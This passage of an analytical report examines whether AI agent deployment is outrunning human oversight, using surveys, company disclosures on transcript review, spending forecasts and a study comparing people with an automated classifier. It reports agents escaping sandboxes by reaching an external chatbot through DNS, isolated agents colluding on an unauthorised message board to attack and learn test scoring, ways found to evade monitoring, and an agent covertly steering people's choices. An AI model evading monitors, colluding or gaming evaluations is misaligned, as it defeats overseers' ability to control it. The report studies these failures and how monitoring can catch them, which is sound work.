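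The critics accept much of this. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Passi and Singh do not expect users to monitor agents constantly, and Dissanayake and colleagues say that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but not enough, and propose six kinds of remedy.

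| Remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Deferring to the agent's answer |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, and a person reviews all the changes together | Too many prompts |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Unnoticed loss of attention |
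| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Fading skills |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Tiredness |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work | Pressure to approve |

A firm can buy software for some of these measures, but others require staff time or changes to people's jobs. The measures also have drawbacks. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often on purpose would teach operators to distrust it, and planted errors could have the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

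The harder problem for supervision by exception is that some mistakes do not look exceptional. The code that ignored refunds passed its checks, and the single fly gave an acceptable answer, so a rule based on those checks would not have sent either case to a person. Reviewers who see only exceptions also lose the routine practice that prepares them for difficult cases. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training because people so rarely have to step in. Firms could reduce both problems by having reviewers redo a random sample of work that raised no alarm, which would uncover some mistakes and keep the reviewers in practice.

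## Whether deployment is outrunning oversight

Public evidence up to late 2026 on whether deployment is outrunning oversight consists mainly of surveys of managers, records of how people use one company's agents, and what AI companies disclose about the agents they run themselves. This falls well short of an ideal test, which would follow the same organisations for several years and measure how much their agents do and how much of that work anyone can check and correct in time.

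### What managers report

Illumio, Rubrik and Cequence have sponsored surveys about AI agents. All three sell security products, so they stand to gain if managers worry about what their agents are doing. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports Illumio's results, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports Rubrik's. Infosecurity Magazine covers Cequence's survey, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) compiled. Gartner, which advises IT departments, ran its own survey in May and June 2025, and IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption* reports the results.

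| Survey | Who answered | What most reported | What fewer reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Rubrik | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | 86% expect agents to outpace their security guardrails within a year | 23% have full visibility into their agents |
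| EMA for Cequence | 202 enterprise technology and security leaders | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no more access than they need | 32.7% apply least privilege when they set agents up |
| Gartner | 360 IT application leaders | 75% are piloting or deploying some form of agent | 13% have appropriate governance for agents |

The headline figures depend heavily on the wording. Visibility seems common in Illumio's survey, at 84%, and rare in Rubrik's, at 23%, but Rubrik's figure is for "full" visibility. Rubrik's 86% is a forecast, so it is not evidence that agents have already outpaced oversight.

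A gap between two answers in the same survey is more informative, because the same people gave both. At least 35% of Illumio's respondents (84% minus 49%) claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Both answers can be true, because a manager can know which databases an agent uses without having a record of each command. But anyone investigating an accident would need that record.

EMA's survey shows a sharper contradiction. At least 61% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access, yet did not apply least privilege. The sample is small, and business surveys seldom use random samples. Even with a random sample of this size, a figure near 50% could be off by about seven percentage points, but that is far too little to explain a gap of 61 points.

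EMA also asked how quickly organisations could respond, which is closer to the definition of a control gap. Only 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. In addition, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so they couldn't review or stop any agents they didn't know about.

More than 80% of Rubrik's respondents said agents take more work to oversee manually than they save. If that is literally true, most of these organisations would be better off without agents, so it is odd that they keep them. Perhaps security staff see the work of oversight more clearly than the benefits to other departments. The answer also suggests that people are putting a lot of work into oversight, even if they think it is not enough.

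Illumio's survey provides some evidence of change over time. 70% of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, says organisations put off restricting a useful new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This is a plausible explanation of how a control gap opens, but the 70% figure covers only the authority given to agents, and checks on them could have improved over the same year.

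In Gartner's survey, by contrast, only 15% of respondents were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which operate without human oversight. At least 60% were therefore piloting or deploying agents without considering fully autonomous ones. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that firms will hold back systems they cannot control. But at least 62% were piloting or deploying agents without governance they regarded as appropriate. The survey also dates from mid-2025, and if Illumio's respondents are typical, organisations may have loosened their rules since.

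EMA also found some restraint. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped, and security was a major factor in nearly half of those cases, or roughly one pilot in seven overall. But many of the abandoned agents kept their credentials and access to live systems, so they could still do damage.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Records of what people did are better evidence than managers' opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents that run on Claude models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, but could see only individual actions by agents that other companies built.

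A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed during the study. Long unattended runs were rare, but they got longer. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

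New users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble and intervene when necessary. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

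Interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision. Users interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with corrections or context in about 3% of turns. In the other 97%, the user may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching at all. The effect of experience may also be smaller than it appears, because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

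Both sides can cite this study. Those who see a control gap can point to the longer turns, the rise in automatic approval and the lower human involvement in difficult work. With other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Sceptics can point to what Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang", in which people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. The testing organisation METR estimated that one Claude model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while almost all turns in Claude Code ended within 45 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs.

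A control gap can exist despite an overhang. Suppose an agent can handle tasks that would take a person five hours, but a firm cautiously gives it only one-hour tasks. If the firm's staff have time to check only half of the agent's work, the firm is still delegating more than it can check.

Across nearly a million actions by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But some customers may review the work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared irreversible, and the important number for control is how many of those went ahead without a person. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a change and usually undo it, so the findings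 may not apply to other work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the records to April 2026, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take nearly ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

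Agents wrote about 3,200 words per prompt for experts in a task's subject and about 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the work had the most to check. They may not need to read it all, since an expert can often tell which parts matter.

These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. That is probably where a control gap is most likely, because no one is following the work as it happens.

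### How much AI companies read of their agents' work

AI companies use agents more intensively than almost anyone else, and they have begun to publish figures on this use. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collect many of these figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI companies' monitors, and they want the US government to set a reporting standard. They argue that companies are handing agents first the work of AI research, then the review of that work, and eventually the decisions.

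In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Each week, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) as potentially harmful. Other software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it does say that the monitors flag one to two in every thousand. This is enough to estimate the share that people read:

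- At two flags per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week, and 50 is 0.0001% of them.
- At one flag per thousand, they imply 100 million transcripts, and 50 is 0.00005%.

People on this safety review read 50 transcripts a week, which is between one in a million and one in two million. This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By a rough calculation, 30,000 agents running around the clock work about 5 million hours a week. If those agents produce all the transcripts, each transcript covers three to six minutes of work on average, and the 50 that people read cover two and a half to five hours in total.

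OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' runs went to review. This is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the companies may divide the work into records of different lengths, so the difference does not show that OpenAI is more careful. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

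No company could have people read every transcript. At ten minutes each, reading 50 million a week would require more than 200,000 full-time reviewers. Reading only the 100,000 flagged ones would require about 420, which would be expensive but feasible for a large AI company. Choosing to read 50 is therefore partly a judgement that the rest are not worth the cost.

The best evidence of a trend in these disclosures concerns delegation. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Leading means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise and approve the results. The review shares are single estimates for each company, so they can't show a trend, but they have probably been falling because it is much easier to start another thousand agents than to hire and train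 reviewers for them.

People still make the biggest decisions at these companies, such as whether to release a model. This oversight does not depend on reading transcripts, but agents can influence the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

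### Why human review thins out

As agents get faster, the steps people still perform take up more of the total time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck there. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at the company first worked more hours than people in March 2026. By August, the agents in interactive sessions alone worked six times as many hours as employees. Yet these sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval.

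Consider a session that lasts ten hours, of which the agent works for two and waits for eight. Removing some of the waiting has the following effect:

| Waiting removed | Length of session | Sessions completed in ten hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 hours | 1 |
| Half | 6 hours | 1.7 |
| Three-quarters | 4 hours | 2.5 |
| All | 2 hours | 5 |

If waiting takes up a share w of the time, removing all of it multiplies throughput by up to 1 ÷ (1 − w). Removing the first four hours of waiting adds 0.7 sessions, while removing the last four adds 3.3. The pressure to remove people from the process therefore grows as they become less involved. Pistillo and colleagues make the same argument using Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slowest part of a process limits its speed. If output rises fivefold and people spend the same time on review, the share they review falls by four-fifths.

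A fivefold gain is the upper limit, and to reach it a company would need enough computing power to keep every agent busy and enough useful work to give them. Some waiting may also do little harm. Someone who opens five sessions and attends to one at a time leaves the other four idle but may still get as much done as they want. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the Anthropic study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

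An agent that is waiting is not running out of control. The 80% figure suggests that people still set the pace in interactive sessions, so deployment does not appear to be outrunning oversight there. A company could speed things up without harm by answering agents' questions faster. The danger is that it might also let agents approve more of their own actions, or have another AI model approve them.

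Agents make this harder by interrupting people for trivial reasons. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who treat an unopened juice box as being as urgent as a bleeding finger. If agents cannot identify which requests are urgent, reviewers will spend time on unimportant ones while important ones wait.

Hochstein also gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers can at least run tests on code they have not read. Lawyers have fewer ways to check work without reading it, so a control gap could appear in legal work at a much lower volume.

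Anthropic employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Oversight at Anthropic is therefore growing, though much of the increase seems to be people using AI to keep track of other AI.

### What a low share of human review does and does not prove

Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, a figure that counts only dedicated safety review. Engineers also look at what their own agents produce. An engineer who reads for an hour each working day covers about 1.2% of the 424 hours' worth of output, which is more than 10,000 times the share that reaches Anthropic's safety reviewers. This reading is a less reliable safeguard, because the engineer is usually checking whether the work is useful and may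 not notice signs of misbehaviour.

Software also checks far more than people do. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that software screens every action on Anthropic's main internal platform before the action runs. In August 2026 it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. People read roughly 220 flagged transcripts in a month, so the software blocked about a hundred actions for each transcript people read. These counts don't show whether it blocked the right actions, and neither company's coverage is complete.

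A tiny sample can reveal a common problem, but ruling out a rare one takes a much larger sample. If a random sample of n transcripts contains no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. If people read 50 random transcripts a week for a year (2,600 in total) and found no misbehaviour, the rate would be below about 0.12%. At 50 million transcripts a week, that limit would still allow almost 58,000 bad ones each week. To show that the rate was below one in a million, people would have to read about 3 million transcripts and find no misbehaviour in any of them.

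The 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic come from those the monitors flagged as suspicious. This makes them better than a random sample for finding serious misbehaviour, but poor for estimating how much the monitors miss. The company's control therefore depends mostly on its software. Human review is largely untested, since Anthropic has not run extensive evaluations of its reviewers and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its own reviewers as future work.

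Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers who process 50 a week could take years to clear them (100 weeks, if they did not speed up in an emergency). But at Anthropic, software filters the flags before people review them. The company already gets about 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. A greater danger is that the software would treat the new flags as the usual noise and show people too few to reveal the pattern.

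Even quick review is not enough if nobody can stop the agent. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had reached an external chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The company's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reading more transcripts would have made no difference, because the right person was already reviewing the relevant one.

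This incident is a documented control gap, as is the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI began containment a week after the attack. Both occurred at a company with unusually good monitoring and technical skill, so similar gaps probably exist elsewhere. For most other organisations, the evidence is managers' survey responses, supported by individual accidents such as the PocketOS deletion. Interactive coding sessions provide the best evidence against a general gap, because their agents spend most of their time waiting for people.

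## What leads organisations to pay for monitoring

Most large companies want better control of their AI, but far fewer are spending heavily to get it. In a survey for the consultancy Avanade of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control its use of AI (Help Net Security, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Only 47% reported heavy investment in security, privacy, governance and regulatory compliance, so at least 40% wanted better control without investing heavily in it. The 47% figure probably overstates the share spending heavily on monitoring, because it includes companies that spend mostly on data privacy or legal compliance.

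Companies' spending on monitoring may have little to do with a control gap. They also buy it because a law requires it, they have had an accident, a seller persuades them, or they want their agents to interrupt staff less often. Demand caused by the gap should grow whenever companies add agents faster than they can check them, but demand that depends on laws or accidents could stay weak for years while the gap widens.

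### How many organisations monitor their agents

New Relic, which sells observability software, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff for its 2026 forecast. According to the business website Under30CEO, 44% said their organisations monitored agentic systems, and respondents expected this to reach 77% within a year. New Relic's own summary, Young's *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*, reports that a quarter of organisations had put agents into production with no monitoring at all. If these two groups include every organisation with agents in production, about 64% of organisations with agents in production monitor them.

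The quarter of organisations with unmonitored agents are good evidence that deployment does not automatically create demand for monitoring, though some of their agents may do work too trivial to need it. The 77% is only a forecast, and reaching it would mean adding 33 percentage points in a year. Coverage figures also do not measure what the tools can detect. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, but 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output.

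Young lists the adoption of AI applications, pressure over security and governance, and the rise of agents as the top reasons for demand for observability. New Relic's *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025) had already said that AI was increasing this demand. This fits Beniger's idea that growth creates a need for control. But observability covers all of a company's software, so these are not specifically reasons to monitor agents. New Relic also benefits if customers believe that AI makes its products necessary.

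A separate edition of the forecast covers 278 people in financial services. In this group, security, governance, risk and compliance ranked first and AI applications second, which suggests that regulation matters more in that industry. Yet 38% of the financial firms monitored their agents, compared with 44% overall. In a sample of this size, a six-point gap could easily be chance, and financial firms may also have fewer agents. Still, the results give no sign that heavier regulation has led to more monitoring.

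Companies also have a commercial reason to monitor their software, because outages are expensive. Under30CEO puts the average cost at $1.85 million an hour, so a tool that shortened an outage by 11 minutes would save about $340,000. The financial firms found and fixed problems 11 minutes faster in total, which Under30CEO credits to better visibility. But those firms monitored fewer of their AI applications and agents than average, so something else probably explains their speed.

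IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. When governance falls behind, 56% press ahead within agreed risk limits and about a third delay deployment. Asked what they would need to manage more autonomous agents by 2027, 30% named real-time monitoring and audit trails, and 33% named legal or contractual rules on the vendor's liability, which a company can use to respond to a control gap by trying to make the vendor pay for damage.

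Other companies may be spending more on governance without having a control gap. The data-software company Cloudera commissioned a survey of 1,500 IT leaders, including 525 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* reports that 28% of those 525 thought AI was advancing faster than their controls could handle, while 49% of respondents said governance and compliance costs had risen faster than expected. If both figures describe the same group, at least 21% saw costs rise faster than expected but did not report a gap. Much of that spending probably went on approving new projects rather than on monitoring.

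### What the market estimates count

Gartner publishes most of the available estimates, but none of them isolates spending on monitoring agents.

| What Gartner counts | Forecast spending in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All AI, including servers and chips | $2.7 trillion |
| AI models and platforms | $64 billion |
| Securing AI | $2.8 billion |
| AI governance platforms, as part of securing AI | $275 million |
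| AI governance, in an earlier forecast | $492 million |

TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* gives the $2.7 trillion figure for total AI spending. Securing AI accounts for about 0.1% of that, but so much of the total goes on hardware that the comparison is not very informative. A better comparison is with the $64 billion that customers spend on models and platforms, a figure Gartner (2026) published in July. They spend about $4.40 on securing AI for every $100 of that.

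The ratio of spending on securing AI to spending on models and platforms is rising slowly. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the former would grow by 83% in 2026 and the latter by 63%. Working backwards from the forecast gives a ratio of about $3.90 per $100 in 2025. Demand for protection is therefore growing a little faster than AI use, as it would if deployment created demand. But laws, incidents and sales campaigns could produce the same trend. The security category also includes protection against outside attackers, and 48% of its spending falls under "other".

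Gartner gives different reasons for growth in different products. In the August release, an analyst attributes the growth to security needs, new vulnerabilities and sophisticated attacks. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, credits regulation. It forecasts $492 million of spending on AI governance in 2026, 79% more than the August figure for governance platforms. The two releases may define the category differently, or Gartner may have lowered its estimate. Either way, an exact figure for this market deserves little confidence.

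Forecasts for AI that monitors other AI are more ambitious, but most of the predicted demand has not yet appeared. Gartner (2025) predicted that these "guardian agents" would take 10–15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. According to AI Era's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, an unofficial summary, they accounted for less than 1% of spending on agents in early 2026, and Gartner expected 5–7% by 2028.

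Sellers may be creating some of the demand. Young reports that the average organisation is moving from about four observability tools to five, after two years of decline, and thinks new AI-specific products are the likely reason. Gartner describes a wave of startups selling AI security and expects larger companies to acquire many of these startups. Startups need customers whether or not those customers have lost control, and a survey showing that a quarter of organisations run unmonitored agents helps them sell. Office-appliance makers had a similar incentive in the 1920s. The advertised problem can still be real, but the number of new products is better evidence of what investors and sellers expect than of what buyers need.

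### What the law requires

A law can make companies pay for monitoring even if they see no commercial benefit. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret or override its output, and stop it safely.

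*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the organisation using the system has much lighter duties than its provider. It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and suspend the system if certain risks arise. How much it must monitor depends largely on the provider's instructions, and the Act does not clearly require it to implement the provider's oversight measures. A hospital using a high-risk agent might therefore receive a dashboard and a stop button, appoint someone to use them, and buy nothing else. Because Article 14 puts most of the burden on providers, it seems more likely to lead them to build monitoring into their products than to create a separate market for it.

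Many agents fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. An agent that tidies an inbox or writes ordinary business software would usually not qualify.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. A major reason was that the technical standards were late. The old deadline of August 2026 may still have created some demand, since companies preparing for it could have bought tools before the postponement. Telukunta and colleagues still gave August 2026 as the date in a paper they published that month.

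Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main benefit of an agent, which is that it works without people. If an agent saves a firm $10 per task and a person paid $100 an hour spends three minutes checking each task, the check costs $5 and removes half the saving. A six-minute check removes all of it. A strict legal duty of oversight could therefore lead a firm to buy a cheaper automated monitor, or to stop using the agent for that work. Stopping would close the control gap without creating demand for monitoring.

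Insurers could create demand in a similar way. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to insure its agents and can get a 40% discount by installing a monitor that costs $30,000. The $40,000 saving makes the monitor worth buying even if the firm thinks it will never catch anything. Under30CEO writes that insurers increasingly ask how companies govern automated tools, but gives no figures. The certification tests for ElevenLabs' insured voice agent were a form of auditing, which need not involve continuous monitoring. So there is little evidence yet that insurers are a major source of demand.

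### What incidents change

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of an organisation extending its monitoring after an incident. METR investigated the break-in in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test they were taking.

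Two researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In October METR reported that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. The same month, OpenAI announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitored every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

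The new coverage includes both evaluations, where the break-in began, and the training runs that the outside researchers found unmonitored. Both events therefore probably influenced the decision, though OpenAI might have extended its monitoring anyway. The unmonitored runs alone had not made OpenAI act sooner. In the terms of Catalini and colleagues, public anger may have raised OpenAI's verification budget by making another failure more damaging. OpenAI runs its own monitoring, so none of this would necessarily appear as a sale.

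Incidents at other companies often lead to much less. In the IBM survey, eight in ten executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations cited a resulting change to their AI governance policy or framework. So 48% of all organisations had an incident but cited no such change. Some may have had only minor incidents or already had adequate policies. Others may have bought monitoring without changing a policy, though a failure serious enough to prompt a large purchase would probably lead to new rules too.

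Companies may also respond to risk by keeping people involved. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August. The Hugging Face break-in may be one reason, but Plumb notes that the data do not establish the cause.

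This new caution did not come with a shift towards monitoring. Asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 26% of respondents chose production observability in August, down from 30% in July, while human review stayed at about 30%. The changes are small, and total spending on monitoring could still rise even if another investment grows faster. The two surveys used separate, self-selected groups, and only 140 people responded in August.

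Even a strong correlation between incidents and monitoring would be hard to interpret, because companies with good monitoring notice more failures than those with none. In Cloudera's survey, 98% of organisations had withdrawn an AI deployment because of hallucinations, errors or unexpected behaviour. Warren Olivier, a Cloudera vice-president, commented, "You can only pull back on a deployment you're watching." A survey might therefore find more incidents at monitored companies even if no incident had ever led a company to buy monitoring.

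### Paying to be interrupted less

Some organisations adopt automated monitors so their staff can spend less time supervising agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how this happened at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Engineers there disliked approving Claude Code's actions one at a time, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip approval. The engineer Kai Zhou began building an alternative in which a small AI model checked each action before it ran. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

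Zhou stopped work on the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Zhou now usually runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 pm until 5 am. Evan Magnussen, engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, said staff no longer had to monitor their agents for hours at a time.

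This account comes from a company describing its own product and relies on satisfied customers, so it cannot show how common such motives are. It does show how demand could plausibly arise without a law or an accident. The automated check let Nuro's engineers run more work than they could have approved by hand, much as the telegraph let Swift and Armour ship more beef than they could otherwise have managed. Nuro wanted a monitor before much of the deployment had happened, so its demand did not depend on first losing control.

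Many organisations appear to want to move faster. In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said AI projects needed quicker authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. A slower manual review can improve control but not speed, while an automated monitor might improve both. Buyers who want to move faster will probably prefer tools that remove approval prompts to tools that give reviewers more to read, even where the agents' work needs closer human attention.

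### Why bundled monitoring is hard to count

A company can buy monitoring separately, build it, or get it as part of the agent. Nuro built its own, then switched to an agent that included it. Neither would have appeared in market estimates as a purchase of monitoring.

| How a company gets monitoring | What it pays for | How market estimates would probably record it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys it separately | A licence or subscription | Spending on monitoring or security |
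| Builds it in-house | Staff time and computing | Mostly wages and general computing costs |
| Gets it with the agent | The agent | Spending on AI models or software |

Suppose 1,000 firms each pay $50,000 a year for a coding agent and $5,000 for a separate monitor. Market researchers will count $5 million of monitoring sales. If the agent's seller then includes an equally good monitor at no extra charge and the firms cancel the separate one, recorded sales will fall to zero, although every firm still monitors its agent. If the seller raises its price by $5,000 to cover the cost, the firms will spend as much as before, but researchers will count all of it as spending on agents.

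The $2.8 billion for securing AI may leave out a good deal of monitoring, because some of it may already be bundled with AI products. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, and Plumb reports that use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% of respondents in July to 59% in August. That increase is too fast to take at face value, since the two surveys had different respondents. Gartner expects the most successful AI suppliers to be those that help companies manage where and how they use AI, and TechCentral.ie reports that companies expect vendors to help them monitor it.

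Bundling also makes demand harder to infer from use. If a company pays $5,000 for a monitor, we can infer that it values the monitor at $5,000 or more, but if it leaves a default setting on, we can infer only that it does not dislike the feature enough to turn it off.

### When the seller watches its own agent

A company that sells an agent has some advantages in monitoring it. The company knows how the agent works, can see failures across many customers, and can protect people who would never have bought a separate tool. It also has a reason to prevent serious accidents, since they would damage its reputation.

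A company that sells both an agent and its monitor has reasons to make the monitor lenient. If it charges by usage, it earns less when the monitor stops the agent. Customers may also blame the product for frequent alerts, and detailed records of the agent's failures could help them claim compensation. The monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if both use the same underlying model. An independent seller has less reason to hide the agent's faults, though it may exaggerate them to keep the customer worried.

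Customers can reduce the conflict by setting some of the limits themselves. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands in their own settings. Gusto, a payroll software company, uses a separate layer to inspect its agents' requests to outside tools. Customers can do either while keeping the seller's monitor.

OpenAI's internal agents have no outside customer to perform this role. The company builds, uses and monitors them itself, so an independent account of the gaps had to come from outside researchers with unusually deep access. Most companies that buy agents cannot demand that level of access. According to IBM's survey, only 21% of organisations continuously monitor the risks of third-party AI, so many probably rely on what the supplier tells them.

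### How to tell the explanations apart

Total spending on monitoring could rise for any of these reasons. Telling them apart requires comparing otherwise similar organisations that differ in one respect.

| Possible source of demand | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| A control gap | Among firms with no legal duty and no incident, those with more agent work per reviewer spend more on monitoring |
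| Law | After the June 2026 postponement, firms with high-risk systems in the EU delay purchases more than other firms do |
| Incidents | A firm's spending rises after its own accident, compared with similar firms that had none |
| Sales effort | Firms that sellers happen to contact buy more than similar firms with the same number of agents |
| Fewer interruptions | Firms buy monitors that replace approval prompts but show little interest in tools that only keep records |

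Comparing companies' control gaps matters most for the second link, from a control gap to demand for monitoring. No published survey appears to report monitoring budgets alongside the number of agents, legal duties and past incidents. In the Avanade survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted a better approach to approval, monitoring and control, compared with 70% of larger companies. The larger companies may already have better controls, or may be more confident in weak ones. Company size is also a poor substitute for the number of agents, since a small software company can run more agents than a large retailer.

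Sellers of agents and monitoring tools could study why organisations pay for monitoring much better using their own records, which show how many agents a customer runs, when it starts paying for monitoring, and whether it increases its use of agents afterwards. They would still need to find out about customers' legal duties and incidents, and to count monitors that customers had built themselves. Customers who chose a monitor before it became the default would be the most informative.

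## How well monitoring catches harmful actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that directly compared how well people and software stop dangerous actions by a coding agent. The software was auto mode, the Claude Code feature that Nuro's engineers adopted. In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

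### People and software on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

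The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as research on automation complacency would predict. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

In everyday use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts, most of which are probably harmless. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused a dangerous command 5% of the time. These rates come from different people, but if they are comparable, the testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users are to refuse an ordinary one.

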